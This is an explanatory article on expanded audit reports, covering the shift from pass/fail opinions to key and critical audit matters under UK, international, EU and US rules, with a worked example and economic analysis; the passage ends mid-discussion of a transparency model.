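# Expanded audit reports, key audit matters and critical audit matters

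## From a pass/fail opinion to the expanded audit report

An expanded audit report contains the auditor's opinion on a company's financial statements and a description of the matters that made that audit difficult or important. For most of the twentieth century, audit reports contained only the opinion, in nearly the same wording for every company. The United Kingdom began requiring expanded reports in 2013. The international standard-setter required them for financial years ending from December 2016, and the United States phased them in between 2019 and 2020.

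### What an audit is

Every year a listed company's managers prepare its financial statements, which include the balance sheet, income statement, cash flow statement and explanatory notes. Managers know the business far better than shareholders do and have reasons to present it favorably, so an outside accounting firm, the auditor, examines the statements. It tests the company's controls, traces samples of transactions to invoices and bank records, and questions the managers' estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. Britain's Companies Act of 1900 required an annual audit of every registered company, and the New York Stock Exchange began requiring annual audit reports in 1934, as Miguel Minutti-Meza recounts in *The art of conversation* (2021), a lecture on the reform.

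The company under audit pays the auditor's fee. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave the audit committee, a committee of the board of directors, the power to appoint, pay and oversee the auditor. The committee meets the auditor during the year and hears in private about the main risks, doubtful estimates and unusual transactions. Shareholders, analysts and lenders get only the audit report, which the company prints with its annual report.

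The terms in that report have technical meanings. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee, because auditors work from samples and forged documents can deceive a competent team. An error is material if it is large enough to affect the decisions of people who use the statements. Auditors often start from about 5% of pre-tax profit, which is £10 million for a company earning £200 million, so a £1 million mistake would not usually matter but a £30 million one would. A clean, or unqualified, opinion means that the auditor has obtained reasonable assurance and considers the statements fair in all material respects. An auditor who objects to one part of the statements can issue a qualified opinion. If the statements mislead as a whole, the auditor issues an adverse opinion. An auditor who could not get enough evidence disclaims any opinion.

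### The old report

Before the reform, a US audit report usually had three paragraphs, and people called it a pass/fail report. It identified the financial statements, described in standard terms what an audit involves, and gave the opinion, according to *The Auditor's Report on an Audit of Financial Statements* (2017), the release in which the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), adopted its new standard.

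Pass/fail audit reports differed little between companies except in names and dates, because audit standards supplied the wording and nearly every listed company passed. A company that learns of its auditor's objection before publication can usually correct the figure, and has good reason to, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, does not normally accept statements whose auditor objects to the accounting. Disputes therefore ended in private, and the published report read the same whether the audit had been easy or hard. Auditors could add a paragraph to emphasise a matter in the statements, but PCAOB staff found such paragraphs in only about 2% of roughly 6,350 companies' filings for 2014, and most of them pointed to a note the company had already written.

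The Center for Audit Quality (2011), a policy body for US audit firms, defended the uniform wording and objected to calling it "boilerplate", meaning wording so general that it would fit almost any company. It argued that the sentence beginning "in our opinion" often condensed thousands of hours of work, and that standard language let investors compare reports. It compared the report to chief executives' certifications of their companies' filings, which it said are no weaker for using the exact words the SEC prescribes. The argument has some merit, because when all clean reports read alike, a departure stands out at once. But that helps only a reader who wants to know whether the company passed, and academic research that the PCAOB cited found that investors used the report for nothing else. The Center for Audit Quality itself wanted the report to explain "reasonable assurance" and "material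 misstatement", which the standard text used without defining.

### Longer wording before 2008

Standard-setters had lengthened the text before. In 1988 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants issued Statement on Auditing Standards 58 (SAS 58), which added sentences on the managers' responsibility for the statements, the auditor's responsibility for the opinion, and the nature of audit testing. Britain's Auditing Practices Board followed with SAS 600 in 1993. Both bodies wanted to narrow the "expectation gap", the difference between what the public thinks auditors do and what they do. The longer text was still the same for every company.

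Innes, Brown and Hatherly (1997), in *The expanded audit report*, tested how much such wording could achieve. ("Expanded" in their title refers to the longer standard text.) They compared the views of auditors and users of financial statements on 18 aspects of the audit. The two groups differed significantly on 14 aspects with the short British report then in use, and on ten with a British version of the SAS 58 report. The researchers, who presented their results to the working party behind SAS 600, called the longer text a partial solution and added that it let the profession raise its status without changing its work or its accountability.

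France went further with its Financial Security Act of 2003, which required auditors to publish a "justification of assessments" explaining judgments behind their opinion. French audit reports could therefore discuss, a decade before British reports did, how the auditor had examined a particular company's provisions or goodwill.

### The complaint after the financial crisis

Several large banks failed or needed rescue in 2008 within a year or so of receiving clean audit opinions. That October, an advisory committee to the US Treasury urged the PCAOB to consider expanding the audit report beyond a pass/fail opinion, because financial statements increasingly relied on estimates. For instance, an asset with no quoted price is valued using a model. The auditor has to judge that model, but the old report did not describe the auditor's judgment.

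At a PCAOB meeting in March 2011, some investors said that fuller reports would have helped them before and during the financial crisis. Three months later, a PCAOB board member said the crisis had "reignited long-smoldering dissatisfaction" with the audit opinion, because many people thought investors should have had a warning.

Auditors knew a good deal that they did not publish, although no rule stopped them from volunteering it. The PCAOB's explanation was that companies might resist, extra statements might expose the auditor to lawsuits, and readers might mistake a comment on one item for a partial withdrawal of the opinion. The auditor would also bear these risks while others got most of the benefit. By this reasoning, only a rule that bound every auditor would change what they published.

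### How the new rules arrived

| Rule-maker | Final rule | First financial years | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Reporting Council (UK) | June 2013 | Beginning on or after 1 October 2012 | Companies with a premium listing in London |
| European Union | April 2014 | Member states had until June 2016 to adopt it | Listed companies, banks, insurers |
| International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board | Approved September 2014, issued January 2015 | Ending on or after 15 December 2016 | Listed companies |
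| Financial Reporting Council, revised rule | 2016 | Beginning on or after 17 June 2016 | All listed companies |
| PCAOB (US) | June 2017; SEC approval October 2017 | Ending on or after 30 June 2019 | Large companies ("large accelerated filers") |
| PCAOB (US), second phase | Same rule | Ending on or after 15 December 2020 | Other companies within the rule |

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK audit regulator, issued a discussion paper in January 2011 and a final rule about two and a half years later. It had already changed the UK's corporate governance code so that audit committees had to describe the significant issues they had considered in the financial statements. When an auditor wrote about a difficult estimate, the audit committee would therefore usually describe it too. Opinion was still divided at the FRC's last consultation. *The art of conversation* reports that 58%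 of the 31 respondents expected readers to become better able to assess audit quality, while 52% warned of boilerplate.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many countries adopt, suggested an "auditor commentary" in 2012. Many respondents wanted more information from auditors about the audit, but thought management should provide any information about the company and its statements. As the IAASB's *Reporting on Audited Financial Statements* (2015) explains, the board then settled on key audit matters (KAMs), the matters of most significance in the current year's audit, and set rules for them in a new standard, ISA 701. It dropped a proposal that every report include a conclusion on whether management was right to prepare the statements on the assumption that the company would stay in business. Auditors would write a separate section on that subject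 only where material uncertainty existed. By 2019 nearly 70 jurisdictions had adopted the IAASB's rules or similar ones.

The American process took longest. The PCAOB issued a concept release (an early consultation paper) in June 2011, a proposal in August 2013 and a revised proposal in May 2016. These drew 155, 248 and 88 comment letters, according to the PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2017). The 2013 proposal introduced critical audit matters (CAMs), the US counterpart of KAMs. The 2016 proposal narrowed the range of matters that could qualify, and the final rule also required auditors to describe how they had dealt with each one. The board adopted the rule on 1 June 2017, and the SEC approved it unanimously on 23 October (Morrison, 2017, *SEC Approves PCAOB's Expanded Auditor Report Standard*).

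Some audits are exempt from the CAM requirement, including those of brokers and dealers, most investment companies, and "emerging growth companies", a legal category for newer and smaller issuers. Other changes to the US report took effect earlier, for years ending on or after 15 December 2017. The opinion moved to the top, and the auditor had to state the year it began serving the company.

### The proposal that regulators dropped

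The PCAOB's (2011) concept release had been bolder, offering four options: an "auditor's discussion and analysis" (AD&A), required and wider use of emphasis paragraphs, auditor assurance on information outside the financial statements, and clearer standard wording.

The name AD&A echoed management's discussion and analysis, the narrative in which a US company's managers explain their results. The auditor would have written a separate document with an open-ended discussion of its views on the audit and on the statements, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *PCAOB Proposes Significant Changes to Auditor's Reports and Related Auditor Responsibilities* (2013), a law firm's memorandum. It could have covered the managers' estimates, their choice of accounting policies, and "close calls", the treatments that the auditor had found hard to accept or reject. Many investors preferred this option, as the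 accounting firm Weaver notes in Weaver's *Will the PCAOB Expand the Audit Report?*

The Center for Audit Quality opposed it on several grounds. It argued that auditors should attest to what managers disclose, not become an original source of facts about the company. If the auditor's account differed from management's, investors would face "dueling" information. The public would also read about close calls without the context that audit committees can get by questioning the auditor. Audit partners might disagree about what counts as a close call, which would make reports less comparable. Managers and audit committees might also talk less frankly to an auditor who was going to publish, which would damage the audit itself.

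The point about consistency is serious, because no standard defines how cautious or aggressive an estimate is. The point about context is weaker, since it would justify withholding almost anything that takes a conversation to explain.

The Center for Audit Quality suggested its own alternatives. Auditors could examine and report on the section where managers describe their critical estimates, or they could use emphasis paragraphs to point readers to the most important notes, without describing any audit work. Some investors disliked the first idea because it would produce one more standard paragraph. The PCAOB rejected it for that reason and because it was complex. It also rejected suggestions that auditors merely list the matters with a cross-reference to the company's notes, and it decided against leaving the report unchanged.

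The 2013 proposal replaced AD&A with CAMs, which kept the auditor in the role of attesting to managers' statements. No one seriously proposed abolishing the opinion, either. "Nobody is saying, 'Get rid of the pass/fail model,'" PCAOB board member Hanson told the Journal of Accountancy that August.

Some investors kept asking for auditors to assess managers' judgment, and even to grade their main estimates. The PCAOB refused in 2017. It reasoned that auditors would grade inconsistently without an agreed framework, that readers might mistake each grade for a separate guarantee, and that the apparent precision of grades would make lawsuits easier. The final rule therefore does not require auditors to publish their assessment of an estimate, or to comment on the quality of a company's accounting beyond whether it is acceptable. Investors had ranked both near the top of what they wanted in a 2011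 survey.

### The argument over critical audit matters

Investors still supported the narrower scheme. They expected it to help them price risk and know where to look in a long annual report, and they valued hearing from an expert who did not work for management. Many companies replied that CAMs would repeat the notes to the financial statements or fill up with boilerplate. They also feared that auditors might reveal information that companies were not legally required to disclose, and that companies would rush to disclose it first. The larger audit firms generally supported CAMs but asked for guidance and protection from liability, while many smaller firms had been less supportive of the 2013 draft. A few commenters suspected that auditors would report too many matters to protect themselves from lawsuits.

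The SEC took the warning about boilerplate seriously. In its approval order, published in the Federal Register (2017), it conceded that this kind of disclosure had gone wrong under its own rules on "risk factors", the dangers that companies must list for investors, and that it had repeatedly issued guidance to get companies to discuss the most significant ones clearly. It expected the definition of a CAM to prevent the same problem, since auditors would have to write about their own judgments in a particular audit. Morrison reported that the SEC's chairman, Jay Clayton, said he was sensitive to the concerns about litigation, boilerplate and less candid talks with audit committees.

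### What the reform was meant to achieve

The three rule-makers described their purpose in similar terms. The FRC and the IAASB spoke of making the audit more transparent and the report more informative. The PCAOB set out the fullest case, and its aims can serve as a yardstick for later evidence:

- to publish information about the audit that only the auditor had, which would narrow the gap in knowledge between investors and auditors and, through it, the gap between investors and managers;
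- to direct readers to the parts of the statements that rest on the hardest judgments, and let them compare those parts across companies and years;
- to equip shareholders to question managers and audit committees, and to vote on the auditor's reappointment;
- to help investors judge how far to trust the statements and, at least in some cases, how good the audit was.

The PCAOB believed that better-informed investors would then put their capital to better use. Supporters of the international standard also hoped that auditors who had to explain their work in public might do it more sceptically and carefully.

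*The art of conversation* compares the change to a vehicle emissions test, after which some owners want to know how their car did against others as well as whether it passed. Regulators wanted readers to learn something about quality but had declined to make auditors report a measure of it, so readers would have to infer it from descriptions of difficulty. In 2017, no one knew how much they could infer. Commenters had given the PCAOB no data or quantified estimates of the rule's effects, and the board's own economic analysis was mainly qualitative.

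## What the UK, international and US rules require

Under all the new rules, the auditor picks a few matters from the year's audit and describes them alongside the opinion, which remains a single judgment on the financial statements as a whole. The rules differ in how the auditor picks the matters and how much the auditor must disclose about each. A report can discuss a doubtful estimate at length without giving the auditor's view of it.

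### The UK rule of 2013

The British rule is the shortest. Its core is two paragraphs, 19A and 19B, in the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK and Ireland) 700* (2013). They covered companies that report on how they apply the UK Corporate Governance Code, a set of principles for boards. Auditors of those companies had to publish:

- the risks of material misstatement that had the greatest effect on the audit strategy, the allocation of resources and the direction of the audit team's efforts;
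- the materiality figure for the statements as a whole, and how the auditor had applied it;
- an overview of the scope of the audit, including how the work responded to those risks and to the materiality figure.

An auditor chooses which risks to report by looking at how many hours and how much senior staff time each one took. A risk that occupied the lead partner for weeks qualifies, but one that the auditor rated as high and settled with a routine check may not. If the auditor substantially changed its view of the risks during the audit, it had to consider telling readers.

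The materiality figure showed readers how large an error had to be to matter. The FRC suggested that auditors might add other details, such as the size above which they report errors to the audit committee, the share of revenue and profit their work covered, and the number of sites they visited.

The rule also required the auditor's account to complement what the audit committee wrote about the significant issues it had considered. If the committee left out something that the auditor had raised and thought should be disclosed, the auditor had to publish it. Paragraph 19A did not require the auditor to give a conclusion on each risk.

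### The international standard

Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 701*, the auditor starts with all the matters discussed with "those charged with governance", usually the board or its audit committee, and then narrows these down twice.

The auditor first decides which of these matters required "significant auditor attention". It must consider the areas with a higher risk of misstatement, its own judgments about items where management also used significant judgment (including very uncertain estimates), and the effect of major events or transactions during the year. From this shorter list, the auditor selects the matters "of most significance" in the audit as the key audit matters.

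The last step is a ranking, so even an easy audit usually yields something to report. The IAASB expects it to be rare for a listed company's auditor to find no KAMs, though this might happen if the company has very limited operations. The signs of significance listed in its guidance include the size of the item, the errors the auditor found, the need for specialists, trouble getting reliable evidence, the severity of any weakness in the company's controls, and long or heated discussions with the board. The standard sets no maximum number of KAMs, but the IAASB warns in its guidance that a long list may defeat the purpose of picking out the most significant matters.

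A high-risk item does not automatically become a KAM. For example, auditing standards presume that every company might commit fraud in recording its revenue. If a company's sales are simple, the auditor may address that risk without much difficulty and not report it as a KAM.

Two kinds of matter count as KAMs but are explained elsewhere in the report. If a matter leads to a qualified or adverse opinion, the auditor must explain it in the section on the basis for that opinion. The auditor must report material uncertainty about whether the company can stay in business under its own heading. The KAM section only refers to those sections. An auditor therefore cannot describe a serious disagreement as a KAM and still issue a clean opinion.

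### The American standard

Under the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, a matter from the current year's audit is a critical audit matter if it meets three conditions:

1. The auditor communicated it to the audit committee, or was required to.
2. It relates to accounts or disclosures that are material to the financial statements.
3. It involved especially challenging, subjective or complex auditor judgment.

The words "or was required to" mean that an auditor cannot avoid publishing a matter by failing to raise it with the committee.

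The second condition requires a matter to relate to a material account or disclosure, but the matter itself does not have to be material. Companies and audit firms had wanted the matter itself to be material, while some investors wanted no materiality condition at all, since many frauds begin with small amounts. The PCAOB kept its condition because it expected the stricter one to leave investors with fewer matters and less information.

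The third condition requires the most judgment. Paragraph .12 lists six factors that the auditor should take into account:

- how high the auditor rated the risk of a material error or fraud;
- how much the auditor had to rely on its own judgment where management had also made difficult judgments or estimates, especially very uncertain ones;
- the nature and timing of significant unusual transactions, and the effort and judgment they required;
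- how subjective it was to apply the audit procedures or evaluate their results;
- the nature and extent of the audit effort, including any need for specialised skill or for advice from outside the audit team;
- the nature of the audit evidence.

One factor may be enough, but the auditor should also consider others specific to the audit. The PCAOB removed two factors from its 2013 proposal, the severity of control weaknesses and the errors the auditor had found. Critics had said these would push auditors toward subjects on which the company had no duty to report. Both are still in the international guidance. The PCAOB also declined to add a factor for the amount of discussion with the audit committee, because it might give auditors and committees a reason to talk less. The IAASB treats the same discussions as useful evidence of significance.

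AS 3101 sets a threshold for reporting a matter, whereas ISA 701 uses a ranking. Under AS 3101, an auditor could in principle find that nothing in a complicated audit was "especially" challenging, or that a dozen matters were. The PCAOB expects at least one matter to qualify in most audits, and an auditor who finds none must state that in the report.

### What each description must contain

For each CAM, the American auditor must:

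- identify the matter;
- describe the principal considerations that made it a CAM;
- describe how the audit addressed it;
- refer to the relevant accounts or disclosures.

The international requirements are similar. For each key audit matter, the auditor explains why it was one of the most significant and how the audit addressed it, and refers to any related note in the financial statements.

Neither AS 3101 nor ISA 701 requires the auditor to publish a finding. A note to paragraph .14 of AS 3101 lists four things the auditor may include, alone or in combination, when describing how it addressed a CAM: its response or approach, a brief overview of its procedures, an indication of their outcome, and key observations. The guidance to ISA 701 lists the same four options.

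An auditor can therefore comply by listing procedures. It might write that it compared the managers' sales forecasts with past results, recalculated the interest rate they used and consulted a valuation specialist. Readers can infer from the clean opinion that the auditor accepted the final figure, but not whether it thought the figure cautious or barely acceptable.

A working group of the PCAOB's investor advisers called the auditor's findings the item of greatest value to investors. Some investors wanted to know, for instance, whether an estimate was balanced, mildly optimistic or mildly pessimistic. The working group accepted that findings would be difficult to mandate and asked the PCAOB only to encourage auditors to include them. The PCAOB did so when it adopted the rule in 2017.

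### Limits on what auditors can write

Both standards forbid wording that amounts to a separate opinion on one item, because an auditor plans its work to support one opinion on the financial statements as a whole. The US report must introduce its CAMs with a set passage explaining that they do not alter that opinion and that the auditor is not giving separate opinions on them. ISA 701 requires a similar statement.

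This makes findings awkward to write. An auditor can probably report that management's interest rate fell within the range that the auditor's own specialists calculated, but it could not add that the account is "fairly presented", because that is the language of an opinion. The PCAOB also forbids auditors from using the description to disclaim or play down their responsibility for the matter.

The rules also limit when auditors reveal facts that the company has not made public, which the IAASB calls "original information". US auditors are not expected to reveal such facts unless they need them to explain why a matter was a CAM or how they dealt with it. Auditors following the international standards should likewise avoid "inappropriately" providing new information about the company, but may include what they consider necessary if the law allows it. The IAASB suggests that they first encourage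 management to publish the information.

The limit is therefore weaker than a ban, and it gives the auditor some leverage, because a company that sees an uncomfortable fact in the draft audit report may prefer to explain it in its own notes. Some commenters on the US proposal welcomed that possibility.

ISA 701 allows an auditor to withhold a KAM if the law forbids disclosure, for example where it could prejudice a money-laundering investigation. In "extremely rare circumstances", the auditor may also withhold a KAM after deciding that the harm from publishing it would outweigh the public benefit, but only if the company has not already disclosed the matter. AS 3101 has no equivalent exception.

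### The record behind the report

For every matter that meets the first two conditions for a CAM, including those left out of the report, paragraph .17 of AS 3101 also requires the auditor to document whether it met the third and why. The record must be detailed enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand the decision.

The international documentation requirement starts later in the selection process. The auditor must record which matters required significant attention and why each was or was not a KAM, but does not have to explain why other matters discussed with the board did not require that attention.

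Suppose an auditor raised 20 matters with the audit committee, of which 15 related to material accounts and eight needed significant attention. US rules would require a written justification for reporting or omitting each of the 15, while international rules would require one for each of the eight. Investors don't see these records, but a regulator inspecting the audit can check whether the auditor had good reasons for leaving a matter out.

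### What the EU rule adds

The EU's 2014 audit regulation applies to "public interest entities", which include listed companies, banks and insurers. Member states can combine the regulation with the international standard, as the Irish audit regulator, IAASA, does in *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 701* (2023). For each KAM at a public interest entity, the auditor must describe the most significant assessed risks of material misstatement, including those due to fraud, and summarise its response. "Where relevant", it must also report key observations about those risks.

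The last requirement goes beyond ISA 701, which makes key observations optional. The words "where relevant" weaken it, though, because the auditor decides what is relevant. Like the UK, Ireland also requires the materiality figure and an overview of scope.

### The revised UK standard

British auditors follow a UK version of ISA 701, which combines the international selection process with the materiality and scope disclosures of 2013. UK law kept the EU's requirements for public interest entities after Brexit. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 701* page lists the November 2019 revision, updated in September 2025, as the edition in force. In October 2025 the FRC consulted on changes after hearing concerns about the length and usability of audit reports. It published a further revision in June 2026, which applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2026, although auditors may adopt it early.

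The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 701 (Revised May 2026)* (2026) extends the duty to report key observations, where relevant, to every audit within its scope. It defines a key observation as a conclusion about a KAM, or an indication of the outcome of the auditor's procedures, that is relevant to users. Its guidance suggests that an auditor could tell readers where management's estimate falls within the range the auditor considers reasonable. This is close to the grading of estimates that the PCAOB declined to require in 2017.

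Under the guidance, auditors need not do extra work to produce an observation, and their wording should not suggest that management is biased. Many KAMs concern a yes-or-no question, such as whether an accounting method is appropriate, and the FRC accepts that the auditor may then have nothing useful to add. The FRC had proposed that auditors comment on all significant qualitative aspects of a company's accounting, but dropped the idea, according to *Revised auditor reporting standards* (2026), an article from the ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales.

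For companies that report against the governance code, the revised standard requires the auditor to describe how internal controls, the checks a company uses to prevent and catch errors, affected the audit. The auditor must also decide whether to publish any "significant deficiencies", which are weaknesses in those controls serious enough to report to the board. It considers whether a deficiency had a significant and pervasive effect on how it assessed risk or responded to it, and whether readers would find the information relevant. A weakness that the company fixed before the end of the year is unlikely to be relevant. Philip Lenton, an audit partner at Deloitte, told the ICAEW that readers might now assume auditors had done more work on controls than they actually had.

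In the UK, auditors of public interest entities cannot withhold a KAM on the ground that publishing it would do more harm than good, and they cannot report that there were no KAMs.

### Which companies the rules cover

AS 3101 exempts audits of brokers, dealers, emerging growth companies, most investment companies, and employee stock purchase and savings plans from the CAM requirement. The requirement does cover business development companies, which are investment funds that mainly finance smaller businesses. Auditors of exempt entities may report CAMs voluntarily.

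ISA 701 originally applied to "listed entities", meaning those with shares or debt quoted on a recognised stock exchange or marketed under the rules of an exchange or similar body. The IAASB's *Narrow Scope Amendments to the ISQMs, ISAs, and ISRE 2400 (Revised)* (2025) replaced that term with "publicly traded entity", which covers any entity whose transferable financial instruments trade through a publicly accessible market mechanism, such as a stock exchange. The change takes effect for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

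The new wording could bring in companies whose securities trade on public platforms that are not recognised exchanges. The effect will vary by country because national rules can define the category more precisely, name particular markets, exempt some types of entity or set size limits.

Under the amendments, the international KAM requirement applies to an unlisted bank, insurer or pension fund only if national law includes it or the auditor chooses to report KAMs. The EU rule already covers unlisted banks and insurers. The revised UK standard applies to publicly traded entities, other public interest entities, and companies that report against the governance code.

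### One company under three sets of rules

In an invented example, a food manufacturer has a pre-tax profit of £100 million, and its auditor sets materiality at £5 million. During the year the auditor tells the audit committee about a large goodwill balance, a small lawsuit and a weakness in the billing system. The example assumes that each rule applies to the company in turn.

**Goodwill.** The company once bought a rival for more than the value of its identifiable assets, and recorded the excess as goodwill. It now carries the acquired business at £700 million, including £600 million of goodwill. Every year, managers must check that the business is still worth at least that much. They expect it to generate £66 million in cash next year, growing by 1% a year after that, and they discount future cash at 10% a year:

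Value = £66 million ÷ (0.10 − 0.01) = £733 million

The business passes the test by £33 million. But at a discount rate of 11%, its value would be £660 million, and the company would have to write off £40 million, eight times materiality. The auditor's specialists consider rates between 9.9% and 10.4% reasonable, which gives values from about £742 million down to £702 million. Management's figure is acceptable but near the optimistic end of that range.

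Goodwill passes all three sets of tests, even though none of it was written off. It qualifies under the 2013 UK rule because it had a large effect on the audit plan and on the use of senior staff. It qualifies under ISA 701 because it is a high-risk, uncertain estimate that needed significant attention and was among the most significant matters in the audit. It qualifies under AS 3101 because the auditor discussed it with the audit committee, the account is material, and testing the forecasts involved subjective judgment.

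The published descriptions could still differ. The 2013 UK report would include the £5 million materiality figure. An international or US report could omit it and list the auditor's tests without giving the results. Under the EU rule or the revised UK standard, the auditor would have to consider whether where management's figure fell within the specialists' range was a relevant observation. If the auditor decided it was, readers would learn that the estimate was on the optimistic side.

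A former supplier is suing the company for £2 million. The company's lawyers think the chance of a loss is remote, so the financial statements do not mention the claim. No auditor would report it, because it had little effect on the audit and needed no significant attention. In the US, it also fails the second condition because it does not relate to a material account or disclosure.

The US and international rules could lead to different outcomes if the claim were harder to assess. Suppose the supplier alleged bribery, and the auditor spent weeks with lawyers before agreeing that the company had no duty to disclose anything. The matter would still fail the US test, however difficult the judgment. ISA 701 treats materiality as one consideration among several, so the claim could in principle become a KAM. The auditor would then have to decide how much it could explain without revealing facts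 the company had kept private.

The company installed a new billing system, and for three months one employee could both change prices and approve invoices. The auditor classed this control weakness as a significant deficiency. It had planned to rely on the system's controls, but instead checked thousands of invoices against contracts and found no material error. The company fixed the weakness before the end of the year.

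Under the 2013 UK rule, the auditor would probably report the risk that revenue was wrong, because the problem changed the audit plan and took a lot of staff time. ISA 701 also supports reporting it. Its guidance gives a new IT system as an example of something that may need significant attention, and includes the severity of control weaknesses as a factor in deciding which matters were most significant.

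The US result is less certain. The PCAOB says a significant deficiency cannot be a CAM on its own, because companies do not have to disclose it and it is not itself part of any account. The audit of revenue could be a CAM, partly because of the deficiency. But matching invoices to contracts is more laborious than subjective. One auditor might decide that the extra effort was enough to make the matter a CAM, while another might leave it out and record the reason in its files.

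Under the revised UK standard, the auditor of a company that reports against the governance code would have to describe how controls affected the audit, whether or not revenue was a KAM. The auditor could explain that it had planned to rely on the billing system but could not. It would probably not publish the deficiency itself, because the company had already fixed it.

The table compares the rules and their likely results for the billing problem.

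| Rule | Which matters the auditor reports | Materiality figure | Finding on each matter | Billing problem in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2013 | Risks with the greatest effect on strategy, resources and the team's efforts | Required | Not required | Probably reported as a revenue risk |
| International, ISA 701 | The most significant of those that needed significant attention | Not required | Optional | Probably reported as a KAM about revenue |
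| EU, 2014 | The most significant assessed risks, including fraud | Not required, though Ireland adds it | Required where relevant | Probably reported as a revenue risk |
| US, AS 3101 | Those related to material accounts or disclosures that involved especially difficult judgment | Not required | Optional | Uncertain |
| UK, revised 2026 | As ISA 701, including the most significant assessed risks | Required | Required where relevant | Effect on the audit described, but probably not the deficiency itself |

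## When a longer report can tell readers something new

A report tells readers something new only to the extent that they could not have predicted it. In information theory, the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds carries one bit, and an answer the reader could nearly guess carries much less. Investors learned very little from a clean opinion because they already expected it, and they may not learn much more from a longer report that names only the matters they expected.

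### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that 98 of every 100 audit reports are clean. (The true share in the United States is over 99%, according to Matsuno (2025), in *The Gatekeeping Expert’s Dilemma*.) News of an event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a clean opinion carries about 0.03 bits and any other opinion about 5.64. The average is:

0.98 × 0.03 + 0.02 × 5.64 ≈ 0.14 bits

The auditor might also name one matter from a list of eight topics, such as revenue, goodwill and tax. If all eight are equally likely, the choice carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, about 20 times as much as the opinion.

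But a reader who has seen last year's accounts may be able to guess the topic. If she is 90% sure of it, and the other seven topics are equally likely, the average falls by three-quarters:

0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 6.13 ≈ 0.75 bits

The expected topic gives the reader only 0.15 bits of information, while any of the others gives 6.13. This suggests that investors will react mainly to surprises, and a *Summary of Paper* from the American Accounting Association (AAA) reports that pattern in US market data.

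The 90% is an assumption, but there are good reasons to think readers can often guess. KAMs and CAMs are drawn from the risks that auditors raise with audit committees. *The art of conversation* explains that most of these risks come from familiar sources: the company's current and past accounts, large transactions, new accounting standards, problems common in the industry, and the audit firm's own "catalogue" of areas to focus on. US companies must also describe their critical accounting estimates, which SEC guidance defines as those requiring management's "most difficult, subjective, or complex judgments", almost the same words used to define a CAM.

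The calculation covers only the topic. The description beneath it could add a great deal, for example by giving the range of values the auditor considered reasonable, but it adds nothing if it is boilerplate, whatever its length.

Bits also do not measure what information is worth to someone making a decision. Suppose an investor can buy a share for £10. She thinks it is worth £12 if the company's goodwill is sound and £5 if it is not, and she puts the chance that it is sound at 90%. The expected value is £11.30, so she buys. She then reads that goodwill was the auditor's main concern. Even if this is a complete surprise and carries the full 3 bits, it is worth nothing to her unless it cuts her estimate of that chance below about 71%, because otherwise she would still buy.

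Suppose instead that the auditor reports whether management's goodwill estimate was on the optimistic side. In one report in five the auditor says that it was, and in those cases the goodwill has only a 60% chance of being sound. In the others the chance is 97.5%, which keeps the average at 90%. At 60% the share is worth £9.20, so she does not buy and avoids an expected loss of 80p. This finding carries only 0.72 bits on average, but before she reads it, it is worth 16p a share to her, because she avoids the 80p loss one time in five.

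### Four ways a disclosure could matter

An expanded report might affect investors or companies by supplying new facts, drawing attention to known ones, showing how hard the auditor worked, or disciplining auditors and managers who know that readers will see a description of what they did. In its economic analysis, published in the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2017), the PCAOB describes similar effects as "informing", "framing" and "monitoring", and treats changes in behavior as an indirect benefit.

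If the auditor reveals something investors did not know, the share price should rise or fall when the report comes out, depending on the news. The PCAOB thought investors might learn more from expanded reports on companies that few analysts follow, since there are fewer other sources of information about them. An average across thousands of companies could hide such an effect.

An expanded audit report can draw attention to a risk that few people would notice in, say, the 23rd note of a long annual report. If professional traders have already read the note, prices should barely move, but small investors might change their minds and analysts might ask managers better questions. Maroun, Duboisée de Ricquebourg and Ecim (2025) interviewed 33 experienced investors for *‘Standard KAMs’, ‘Canary KAMs’, and ‘Naughty KAMs’*. The investors ignored generic key audit matters (KAMs). KAMs about risks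 they already knew either reassured them or prompted them to follow up with management, while KAMs about unfamiliar risks were most likely to change their decisions.

Readers might trust an estimate more if the report describes demanding tests, and doubt it if the description is thin. Investors would then accept a lower return from companies whose audits looked thorough, and shareholders would use the descriptions when voting on whether to reappoint the auditor. But an audit is a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot easily judge even afterwards. If the auditor agrees with management's estimate, readers cannot tell whether the auditor checked carefully or gave in.

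Having to describe the audit in more detail can discipline both auditors and managers. An auditor who must describe its goodwill testing may test goodwill more carefully, and a manager who expects the description may choose a safer estimate or write a fuller note. These changes happen before the report comes out, so a flat share price on publication day is not evidence against them. If the expected description leads the company to disclose new facts in its own notes first, the audit report can appear to repeat what the company has already said, even though investors would not otherwise have learned those facts.

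| Channel | Share prices | Readers | Companies and auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts | Move on publication, most where the matter is unexpected | Revise their forecasts | Need not change |
| Attention | Move little if traders already knew the facts | Study the relevant notes and question managers | Explain the highlighted items better |
| Evidence of effort | Include a smaller discount for risk where the audit looks thorough | Trust the figures more or less, and vote accordingly | Audit firms compete on work they can show |
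| Discipline | Need not move on publication; the cost of capital may fall over time | Benefit even if they never open the report | Do more audit work and improve notes before publication |

### Models of a more open auditor

The PCAOB supported its case for discipline with the economist Bengt Holmström's result that any additional information about an agent's actions, however imperfect, can make both the agent and the person who hired the agent better off. The result assumes that both parties can write the information into their contract. Investors do not write the auditor's contract, and accounting theorists have shown that openness can backfire in such cases.

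*Does Audit Transparency Improve Audit Quality and Investment Efficiency?*, a working paper by Chen, Jiang and Zhang (2014), models investors, a manager and an auditor. The investors must decide whether to fund a project that will either pay off or fail completely. The manager wants the money and always reports good news. The company's accounting records point to the project's true prospects with probability q, and the auditor's evidence matches those records with probability γ, the audit quality. This quality can be high or low, and the auditor can raise the chance of high quality by working harder. Investors also have their own research, which varies in accuracy.

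An audit opinion is right about the project if both the records and the evidence are right, or if both are wrong and the errors cancel out:

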